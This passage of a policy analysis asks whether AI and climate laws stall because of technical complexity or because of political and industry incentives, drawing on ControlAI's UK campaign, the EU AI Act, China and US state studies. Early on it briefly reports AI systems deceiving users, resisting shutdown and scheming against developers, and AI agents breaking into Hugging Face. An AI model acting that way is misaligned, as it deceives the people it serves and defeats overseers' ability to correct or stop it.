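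Comparisons with other industries come closer to an explanation. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before selling a medicine. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should have to meet a similar standard. A parliamentarian can repeat this argument to a constituent, and García Martínez thinks this matters because politicians are reluctant to speak about what they cannot explain in their own words.

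The argument's weak point is its comparison of AI to bridges. Engineers know what loads a bridge must carry, but AI researchers do not yet agree on what a company would have to show to prove a model safe. Someone who accepts the principle could still ask exactly what the law should require.

Some parliamentarians did learn technical facts that changed how they saw the problem. They were surprised that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. García Martínez explains this by saying that AI is "grown, not built". She also had to correct mistakes, such as the belief that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Such misunderstandings leave people with no reason to want a law, but a good explanation can correct them.

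Even a perfect experiment on whole briefings could not separate the complexity explanation from the incentive explanation, because a parliamentarian might sign after understanding the danger, seeing Bill Gates's name or seeing the poll. To do that, ControlAI would have to randomly assign some parliamentarians to receive only the technical explanation and others only the names or the polling. It could also ask them a few weeks later to explain the problem in their own words.

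The statement's wording makes the signatures harder to interpret. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a parliamentarian can endorse it without forming her own view of the risk. The sentence about superintelligence and security commits her to more, but she could also accept that on trust.

Legislators rely on experts for most technical subjects, but they can shift their trust from one group of experts to another. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, Jay Obernolte, said that more members of Congress were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. A parliamentarian who signed because of a list of names may change her mind when shown a different list. She would be harder to sway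 if she understood why tests may not reveal what a model can do.

### From signatures to legislation

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, saying that a person could "go home very aware" and still not know. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. A legislator who accepts the whole argument but has no measure to support will have trouble acting on it.

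Some legislators did act. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on an international moratorium, and members questioned ministers about the government's plans. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence in Canada. This activity suggests that legislators were giving the subject some of their limited time.

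On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he had drafted with the group's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one threatening large-scale loss of life. It would also have required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it.

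The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In October, the government proposed adding its own clause on AI incidents to the same bill, but commentators did not read it as a power to shut systems down. Sobel's amendment may have encouraged ministers to write the clause, but they had also seen AI agents break into Hugging Face in July, so the timing does not show that the amendment influenced them.

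ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly for a campaign with about three people briefing politicians in Britain. It gained the support of 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained 246 in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. But Zero Hour asked parliamentarians to support a particular bill, whereas those who sign ControlAI's statement can later reject almost any specific measure.

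About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, roughly 7 per cent of the Commons. At the same average pace, ControlAI would need about eight more years to sign up a majority. The pace might increase as more MPs join, but British governments do not usually wait for backbenchers to assemble a majority. A government with a majority can pass a bill whenever its ministers choose to and its MPs vote for it.

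ControlAI had little access to those ministers. lgonza and the co-author found that official records list at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. ControlAI also chose to focus on backbenchers and peers, though it did brief the prime minister's office.

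Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, calls awareness the necessary first step, because countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without genuine conviction. The British campaign is consistent with awareness being a first step. Parliamentarians who had barely heard of the risk signed a public statement about it, and a few of them proposed a law. But signing demanded little of them, so the campaign has not yet shown whether they would act on their conviction if it meant voting against their party or putting jobs in their constituencies at risk. Progress beyond a proposed law depended on ministers, who had their own experts and reasons to hesitate.

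## Whether more expertise in government brings faster rules

If politicians are slow to act mainly because they don't understand the dangers of AI, the governments with the most expertise should be the first to pass rules. Britain counts against this, because it has one of the world's strongest teams of AI testers but no law on frontier AI.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into AISI that November. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes AISI as the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had promised several governments to submit models for such tests.

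Even a hundred experts can do little with a model they cannot access, and that access has already lapsed once. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration stopped testers outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that AISI had only recently resumed its work on them in October 2026.

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The planned bill would have required companies to give AISI their models, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Early in 2025 ministers delayed the bill until at least the summer. That June they delayed it by at least another year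 because they wanted a larger bill that covered copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*.

The reported reasons have little to do with understanding. Computing attributes the first delay to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. One of the Guardian's sources said a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers thought it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A senior Labour source, however, said there were "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain. If so, ministers may have been unsure what to write, which is nearer to the complexity explanation. Both sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to describe the delay as they did.

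Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass. Musicians and publishers were already fighting AI companies over the use of their work in training, and that dispute is unrelated to loss of control.

By autumn 2026, ministers had changed their tone more than their plans. In September, Narayan (2026) told a parliamentary committee only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", and pointed out that a country cannot isolate itself from openly distributed models. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers in these plans, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater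 safeguards*. Breese (2026) reported that month, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers had not settled how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

AISI's staff can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power station, but they cannot decide how much of that risk the country should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm first, and said the decision belongs to ministers who answer to Parliament. For now, companies decide for themselves. They told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that they use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

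Some British evidence supports the complexity explanation. Two parliamentary committees called for a law after taking evidence on AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights did so in September, and that it also called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain. But a committee can recommend a law without having to placate Washington or explain a lost investment, so its members had less to lose than ministers did.

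Burnham admitted to MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet", as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports. He credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding far above its level a few months earlier. AISI had existed for three years by then, so its experts' knowledge seems to have been slow to reach the people who decide what Parliament debates.

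Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. It is too early to know whether a bill will follow. If one does, the view that technical complexity slows governments will be more plausible for Britain than it is now, though the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions could also have prompted the bill.

### The European Union legislated first and hired later

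The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, such as in hiring or policing, and placed no duties on general-purpose models as such. National governments discussed adding such duties before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and France, which was then chairing their meetings, proposed a version in May of that year. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own text, which included duties for companies that build the models behind products like ChatGPT.

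In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves. They preferred codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, and argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the Act.

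In eighteen months, France went from proposing duties on AI models to resisting them. Its officials are unlikely to have understood AI less by the end. But France had gained Mistral, a start-up founded in 2023 that built its own models and lobbied against the rules. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. French officials might honestly have concluded that rules on models were a mistake, but the timing fits the incentive explanation better.

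Companies also met with the Commission far more often than anyone else did. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics. The count measures access, not influence, and the duties on general-purpose models remained despite this imbalance. Parliament's negotiators insisted on them, and the governments accepted a compromise that December after about three days of talks.

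Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Negotiators could agree on this threshold without first agreeing on how dangerous any particular model was.

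The Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, the month after the deal, and planned for more than 140 staff. So the EU agreed to binding rules before it had a body of specialists comparable to AISI, and it hired specialists because it needed them to implement the law. This is nearly the opposite of what the complexity explanation predicts.

A shortage of expertise caused more trouble once the EU had to apply the Act. A code of practice telling providers how to comply with the duties on general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before those duties began. The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which the Commission justified partly by saying that the technical standards for companies were not ready. Writing such standards is slow, specialised work. But leaders of more than 40 European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause,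 so the missing standards also gave the Commission a convenient reason to grant something industry wanted.

### Quick rules in China

China produced binding rules on generative AI faster than the EU or any American state. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version took effect that August. The agency could reuse parts of its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and voices, including a register in which companies must file details of their algorithms.

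China could move quickly because its ministries and agencies can issue AI rules without a vote once the leadership has set the direction. This removes most of the stages at which a bill in Congress might fail. China has been slower when it has tried to use its normal legislative process. The State Council, its cabinet, included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025.

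China's generative AI rules deal mainly with what a public chatbot may tell people. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination, protect personal data and submit to a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, although a loss of control could begin inside a laboratory. A national standards committee discussed people losing control of AI in a September 2024 safety framework, but the framework is voluntary. China therefore acted fast on a danger its leaders already cared about, the spread of unapproved information, but this is much weaker evidence of how quickly it would act on catastrophic risk.

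Expertise did affect the content of the rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how China makes AI policy, found that academics and company researchers had a good deal of influence on the details. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which nobody training a model on billions of web pages could do. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

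### What Congress lost in 1995

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain science and technology to its members. The office wrote some 750 studies on subjects from polygraphs to missile defence. In its last years it had about 140 full-time employees and a budget of about $22 million a year. The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 closed it because they wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and some of them thought the office slow or biased. They also cut the staff of House committees by about a third.

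People who want Congress to regulate AI often regret the 1995 closure of its Office of Technology Assessment, because overstretched staff now rely heavily on lobbyists for technical advice. Other programs fill part of the gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices as fellows since 1973, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a team for science and technology assessment in 2019. But fellows usually leave after a year or two, about when they have learned how Congress works.

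It is much less clear that OTA would have made Congress act. In 1991, OTA published a long study of ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but Congress passed no limit on them. Comparing Congress before and after 1995 doesn't help much either, because the parties moved further apart over the same years, which also made laws harder to pass.

The closure also shows that politicians choose how much expertise to have. A majority that dislikes regulation has less use for an office that keeps finding problems to regulate. A legislature may therefore have few experts and few rules because its members wanted neither.

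### Fifty legislatures compared

American states allow a better comparison because their fifty legislatures work under similar constitutions and have faced the same technology at the same time. The bills that researchers have counted mostly cover deepfakes, discrimination, government use of AI and similar matters, so they are evidence about whether expertise speeds up AI laws in general, but only indirect evidence about whether it speeds up laws on catastrophic risk.

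Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, proposed that states face a material barrier and an ideological one. A state may lack the money and institutions to act even when it recognises a risk, or it may have the means but dislike regulation. The researchers used 385 AI bills tracked by the Brookings Institution, with at least one from every state. They compared the number of bills in each state with five features: the age of its population, income per head, success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and how its people vote.

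Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome but does not estimate the separate effect of each feature. Two combinations went with many bills. One was a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and the other was high income with a Democratic governor. Denford and colleagues found that the first accounted for between 50 and 75 per cent of the states with many bills. States with few bills tended to vote Republican, to have an older and poorer population, or to have an older population and a Republican governor.

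Party appears in both combinations of conditions associated with many bills, while high income appears in only one, so political appetite looks like the more consistent condition. For bills that set up oversight of AI, though, high income appears in both. More importantly, the study counts bills introduced, which legislators can introduce with no hope of passing them, and it doesn't measure what legislators knew. Income is a rough guide to what a state can afford, but a rich state's legislature may still know nothing about AI.

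*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same researchers, examines what happened to the bills and adds a measure of human capital, which covers education, patents, science degrees and high-tech jobs. States that scored low on this measure tended not to pass AI bills, as the complexity explanation would predict. The researchers suggest that legislators there have fewer local experts to consult. But these states also seldom rejected bills, and instead left them in committee. More highly educated states had more failed bills and a higher failure rate, perhaps because they attempted more ambitious laws.

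A state with a higher failure rate can still pass more laws. Suppose an educated state introduces 40 bills, passes 6 and rejects 10, while a less educated one introduces 5 and leaves them all in committee. Only the educated state has passed any laws, even though its failure rate is 25 per cent and the other's is zero because none of its bills were rejected.

Denford and colleagues also found that rich, Democratic-leaning states often did not pass their bills. They speculate that technology companies there persuaded legislators to stall, but offer no direct evidence. There are also too few states to cover every combination of the six features in their analysis. Each feature can be high or low, which makes 64 possible combinations, so many have no matching state and the analysis has to rely on assumptions about what such a state would do.

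An earlier study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. It measured each legislature's professionalism with an index that is higher where legislators are better paid, sit for longer and have more staff. Professional legislatures were no more likely than others to introduce AI bills. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment was high and somewhat more likely when Democrats controlled the whole government. The paper's supplement covers how far bills advanced, from introduction to the governor's signature. Bills tended to advance less far in more professional legislatures, though an association at least that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The share of people with a degree made no clear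 difference.

The study covered only 27 laws, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Other political scientists have found that professional legislatures take on more complex regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI innovation in the US states*. Parinandi has since found that institutional capacity and party both shape where different kinds of AI policy appear, according to Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025).

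*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, is the largest of these studies and followed 1,419 bills from 2017 to 2026. It examined two stages, getting a floor vote and then becoming law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and agreement between the parties mattered most for becoming law after that. Bills may stall in the committees that ought to know most about them simply because those committees receive the hardest bills.

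| Study | Bills | How it measured expertise or capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 181 | Professionalism of the legislature | No clear link with introducing bills |
| Denford and colleagues, first study | 385 | Income and poverty | Richer states introduced more, mostly if Democratic |
| Denford and colleagues, second study | 386 | Education, science degrees, high-tech jobs | Low-skill states seldom passed bills, high-skill states had more failures |
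| Khan and colleagues | 1,419 | Referral to specialist committees | The main barrier to a floor vote |

None of the studies finds that expertise reliably brings faster laws, but a real benefit could be hidden because places with many AI experts, such as California, New York and Britain, also tend to have many AI companies. Suppose expertise raises the chance of a law by 20 percentage points, a large AI industry lowers it by 20, and states have either both or neither. The two groups of states would then pass laws equally often, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that expertise had no effect.

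States have also tried to gain expertise directly by appointing committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with such committees, 18 of which had published reports, and cites a study in which those states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is the best state-level evidence that learning leads to legislation. But a state whose leaders already want a law is also more likely to set up a committee, so their support may explain both the committee and the law.

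### Better laws, or a substitute for them

Expertise may improve the quality of a law more than its speed. China's regulators dropped a demand that no company could have met, and one of Zelizer's briefings made legislators more wary of a bill with a drafting error. An expert who finds a fault like that delays the bill but improves it. Comparing governments by date of enactment would miss this improvement, and would rank a government that passed a useless law in 2024 above one that passed a good law in 2026.

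Governments may also build expertise because it is easier than making rules. Hiring scientists meets little opposition, costs little by a government's standards and lets a minister say truthfully that she is acting. The state bills fit this explanation. Legislators had passed 44 of the 114 bills (39 per cent) that Denford and colleagues class as responsible governance, compared with 15.5 per cent of those on transparency and trust. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills were mostly ordinary institution-building that few people minded. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, 34 states were studying AI in June 2025, while legislatures had passed 22 of the 260 measures introduced that year. Many of those measures were still under consideration, so the final share would have been higher.

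North Carolina shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The executive branch could, on its own authority, set up oversight teams and inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, but only the legislature could give the public a right to sue. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) found that two bills with enforcement provisions were still in committee and had not been voted down. One interviewee said the staff meant to carry out the plans were already overwhelmed. The paper concludes that limited capacity, hopes for economic growth and industry influence can all operate at once, and this case does not provide a way to separate their effects.

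Whether an expert body replaces a law or prepares for one depends partly on what it is allowed to do. Narayan compared Britain's approach to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. He concluded that new institutions matter as well as new laws. But an Act of Parliament created those inspectors, and it let them enter a mill without the owner's consent and make rules he had to obey. AISI's staff have far more technical knowledge of what they inspect than the factory inspectors had, but they still need the company's permission to see it.

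## What climate policy shows

Climate change is the best-documented case of governments acting slowly on a scientific warning. Scientists settled the main facts long ago. If the difficulty and uncertainty of the science had been the biggest obstacles, policy should have sped up as the evidence improved and more people heard about it.

### Why waiting looks safe

Many educated people misunderstand a part of climate science that bears directly on how soon to act. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description of how emissions affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, taken from a summary for policymakers by the UN's climate science panel. They then asked the students to sketch the emissions that would make the concentration rise gradually to 400 parts per million and level off by 2100.

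The task requires only an understanding of how a bathtub fills and drains. The water stands for the carbon dioxide in the air, the tap for human emissions, and the drain for the oceans and plants, which at the time removed about half as much as people emitted. Suppose the tub holds 100 litres of water, the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5.

| Tap (litres a minute) | Change in water each minute | Water after 20 minutes |
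|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | 200 litres |
| 7 | +2 | 140 litres |
| 5 | 0 | 100 litres |
| 3 | −2 | 60 litres |

If the tap stays at 10, the water keeps rising, and even a 30 per cent cut only slows the rise. Yet 84 per cent of the students drew paths that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds claimed that the concentration could stabilise while emissions stayed above removal. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

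This mistake makes waiting look safer than it is. Suppose the tub overflows at 200 litres, and it takes ten minutes to turn the tap down steadily from 10 litres a minute to 5, the rate at which the tub drains. The water will rise by 25 litres while the tap is being turned down. Someone who waits until the tub holds 180 litres will flood the bathroom, because she needed to start by 175. In a 2007 survey, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to wait and see or go slow on cutting emissions. Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, calls risk communication a major bottleneck that keeps science from playing its proper role in climate policy.

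The sketches are good evidence that the problem is hard to grasp, but weaker evidence that this is why policy was slow. A person can understand that emissions must fall and still not want to pay for the cuts, and the sketches do not show whether the students who drew the right path also wanted faster cuts. In surveys from the same period, majorities in many countries said they supported action on climate change, but large majorities opposed policies that would raise the price of fossil fuels.

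### What more information changes

Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and campaigners have tried to correct this by telling them. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment on 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. It shifted their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th at most, and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

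Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues had found much the same in 2022 when they combined 43 experiments on climate change and genetically modified food. People evidently understood messages about the scientific consensus, which raised their estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts rose by only 0.12. A single message is a weak test of this approach, though, and campaigners hope that many small shifts will add up.

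Greater scientific ability does not bring agreement either. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, compared people's concern about climate change with their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. They surveyed 1,540 American adults and also asked about their political and cultural outlook, according to Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*. Under the information deficit model, the highest scorers should have been the most worried.

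Across the whole sample, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried. The correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in concern. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, from Kahan's research group, reports that the less concerned averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22 on the quiz, and the more concerned averaged 12.3.

That average hid a large split. People with an egalitarian outlook tended to be more worried the higher they scored, while individualists who respect traditional authority tended to be less worried the higher they scored. As a result, disagreement was greatest among the people who were best at science.

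Kahan and colleagues explain this by a conflict of interest. A woman in a mining town who changes her mind about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends. She has an interest in believing what her neighbours believe, and being good with numbers helps her defend that belief. On this account, incentives shape what people believe as well as what they do.

Other researchers have challenged parts of it. A 2016 study of six countries by Jing Shi and colleagues found that people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, so general scientific knowledge may have been the wrong thing to measure. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported in 2023 that people with better numerical skills were no more prone to politically motivated reasoning than others in a large sample of Americans. In the 27-country experiment, the consensus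 message worked better on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, who had more to learn from it.

Kahan's survey also questioned each person only once, so it cannot show that learning science polarizes people. Two people who trust different newspapers could each reason well and reach opposite conclusions. The safest reading is that specific, relevant facts shift opinion a little, but that teaching everyone more science would not have ended the American dispute.

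### What Exxon knew

Oil companies understood global warming early but were not among the first to support action on it, which suggests that understanding does not reliably lead to support. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every available global temperature projection that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of them, usually with outside researchers.

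Supran and colleagues then compared the projections with the warming that followed and found that 63 to 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable around 2000.

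Exxon's research arm included one of the projections in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among managers. Yet the company later bought advertisements in major publications suggesting that scientists understood the climate poorly and disagreed about it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. A company spokesman replied that ExxonMobil's understanding had developed along with that of the wider scientific community. Supran and colleagues would largely agree, since they argue that Exxon knew as much as everyone else in the field, but the reply does not explain the advertisements.

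Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against Exxon, but anyone can check their comparison against the temperature record. The comparison's main limitation is that Exxon had far more at stake than almost anyone else. Its conduct shows that a well-informed organisation can oppose action that threatens its business, but a senator with no oil in her state might respond to the same briefing quite differently.

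Exxon's campaign also depended on the complexity of climate science, as the theory of manufactured doubt would predict. The advertisements could mislead only readers who were unable to check the science themselves.

### How much lobbying mattered

The United States came closest to a national limit on emissions with the Waxman–Markey bill. Under its cap-and-trade scheme, the government would have issued a limited number of emission permits, which companies could have bought and sold. The aim was to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. The Senate gave up on it in July 2010.

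In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated how much organisations spent lobbying Congress on climate change. He searched the reports that American lobbyists must file for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", and counted part of each industry's lobbying spending as climate lobbying, in proportion to the share of its reports that matched. The total from 2000 to 2016 was over $2 billion, or 3.9 per cent of all lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil-fuel companies $370 million and the transport industry $252 million. Industries that produced or used fossil fuels, together with the main business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

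Companies spent the most on climate lobbying when a law looked likely. Members of Congress introduced 248 climate bills in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, and lobbying spending totaled $715.5 million. In 2013 and 2014 they introduced almost as many bills, 234, but spending was only $228.9 million. Republicans controlled the House by then, Barack Obama would probably have vetoed anything that weakened climate policy, and most of the bills were symbolic.

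Brulle measures lobbying spending and does not claim to measure influence. The House passed the bill in the year when lobbying peaked. Companies within the same industry also disagreed. Utilities that burned a lot of gas tended to lobby for the bill, while those that burned a lot of coal tended to lobby against it. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy issues in which the amount each side spent had few consistent effects, while the bias towards keeping existing policy was very strong.

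Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure influence itself. They began with a prediction market in which people could buy contracts that paid out if Congress passed a cap-and-trade law. If a contract paying $1 costs 40 cents, traders as a group put the chance of passage at roughly 40 per cent.

Meng and Rode then compared these prices with the share prices of companies that had lobbied on the bill. Suppose a company's shares fall by 0.5 per cent relative to the rest of the stock market when the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents, which is a rise of 10 percentage points in the bill's chances. Certain passage would then cost the company about 5 per cent of its value, compared with no chance of passage. This method let them identify winners and losers without relying on what companies said about themselves. Companies that expected to gain or lose more also spent more on lobbying.

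Meng and Rode then used a model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit to estimate how much the spending had changed the bill's chances. The losers, which included Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, had more influence for their money. Although the winners spent more, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works.

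According to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, they combined this with an estimate that the emissions the bill would have prevented will do $467 billion of damage worldwide:

(55% − 42%) × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

On these figures, lobbying raised the bill's chance of failure from 45 to 58 per cent, so more than three-quarters of that risk would have existed without any company lobbying. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other causes that people often cite: the Democrats lost the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate after Senator Ted Kennedy died, Obama put health care first, and the conservative Tea Party movement grew. But the estimate covers only lobbying on this bill, not the decades of advertising that may have helped to make 60 votes so hard to find.

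The 13 points are a rough estimate that also depends on several assumptions. Prices must reflect what traders believed, although few people traded in this market and one large trader could have moved it. Meng and Rode also had to infer lobbying's power from how much companies chose to spend, because nobody could watch it change a senator's vote. Meng's earlier paper on the same bill, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (2014), found that lobbying brought similar returns to winners and losers. If that were right, the winners' higher spending should have helped the bill.

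Lobbying seems to have much less effect on an ordinary proposal. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008 and estimated that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. But more than 70 per cent of the policies never got out of committee, and lobbyists have little reason to fight a proposal that is already failing. They had more reason to fight over Waxman–Markey, which was a close contest with an enormous amount of money at stake.

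Kang also shows why companies lobby even when they expect to change little. A group would need to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points if nobody else lobbied. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so a change of that size was worth over $6 million.

Meng and Rode suggest that a future bill could reduce this opposition by giving free permits to the companies likely to lobby hardest against it. The Waxman–Markey bill already included many free permits, and Meng's earlier paper found that industries that qualified for them did better on the stock market than similar industries that did not. The approach is unpopular because it rewards polluters. Free permits would not help if senators had opposed Waxman–Markey mainly because they did not understand it.

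### The same science, different laws

In 2008, a year before the House vote, British MPs passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to three. The Act required the government to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050. It also introduced five-year limits on emissions and an independent committee to advise on them. The MPs had the same reports from the UN's climate panel as American senators did, and there is no reason to think they understood the bathtub problem any better.

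British politicians had much more to gain. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had campaigned for the law since 2005. Almost 200,000 people contacted their MPs about it, and 412 MPs signed a motion in its support. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted voters to see his party as greener, so Labour and the Conservatives competed to look serious about climate change.

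Opposition was also weaker in Britain, which had closed most of its coal mines by then and had only a few thousand miners left, while the United States had more than 80,000. A British government with a majority in the Commons also did not need the equivalent of 60 out of 100 votes in the US Senate.

The comparison makes Britain look slightly better than it should, because its 2050 target required almost nothing of voters in 2008, whereas the American permit scheme would have started in 2012. The two countries also differed in other ways, and it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered. But better public understanding of the science does not convincingly explain the gap.

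Australia is a useful case because it allows a comparison between two governments of the same country. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a conservative government that had campaigned against it abolished it in 2014, although scientists had not become any less certain about climate change in those two years.

The United States eventually passed a major climate law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act. The law paid companies and households to use cleaner energy and did not limit their emissions, so it had many beneficiaries and few obvious losers. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In 2025, a Republican Congress ended many of the payments early, although some of the factories they had supported were in Republican districts. The benefits had made the law easier to pass but did not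 protect it when the majority changed.

### Conflict at home

In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes found that complexity sometimes helped climate laws pass. She studied American states that required electricity companies to buy some renewable power. Some opponents let these laws through because they did not foresee how much the laws would cost them. Stokes calls this the "fog of enactment". Texas, for example, passed such a requirement in 1999, and wind power then grew much faster than expected.

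The laws' effects became clear once they were in force, and companies that were losing money began to fight them. Ohio passed a renewable energy requirement in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it back in 2019. The 2019 law also rescued two nuclear plants, and prosecutors later showed that the electricity company FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House to get the law passed. In Stokes's cases, better understanding made both supporters and opponents more effective.

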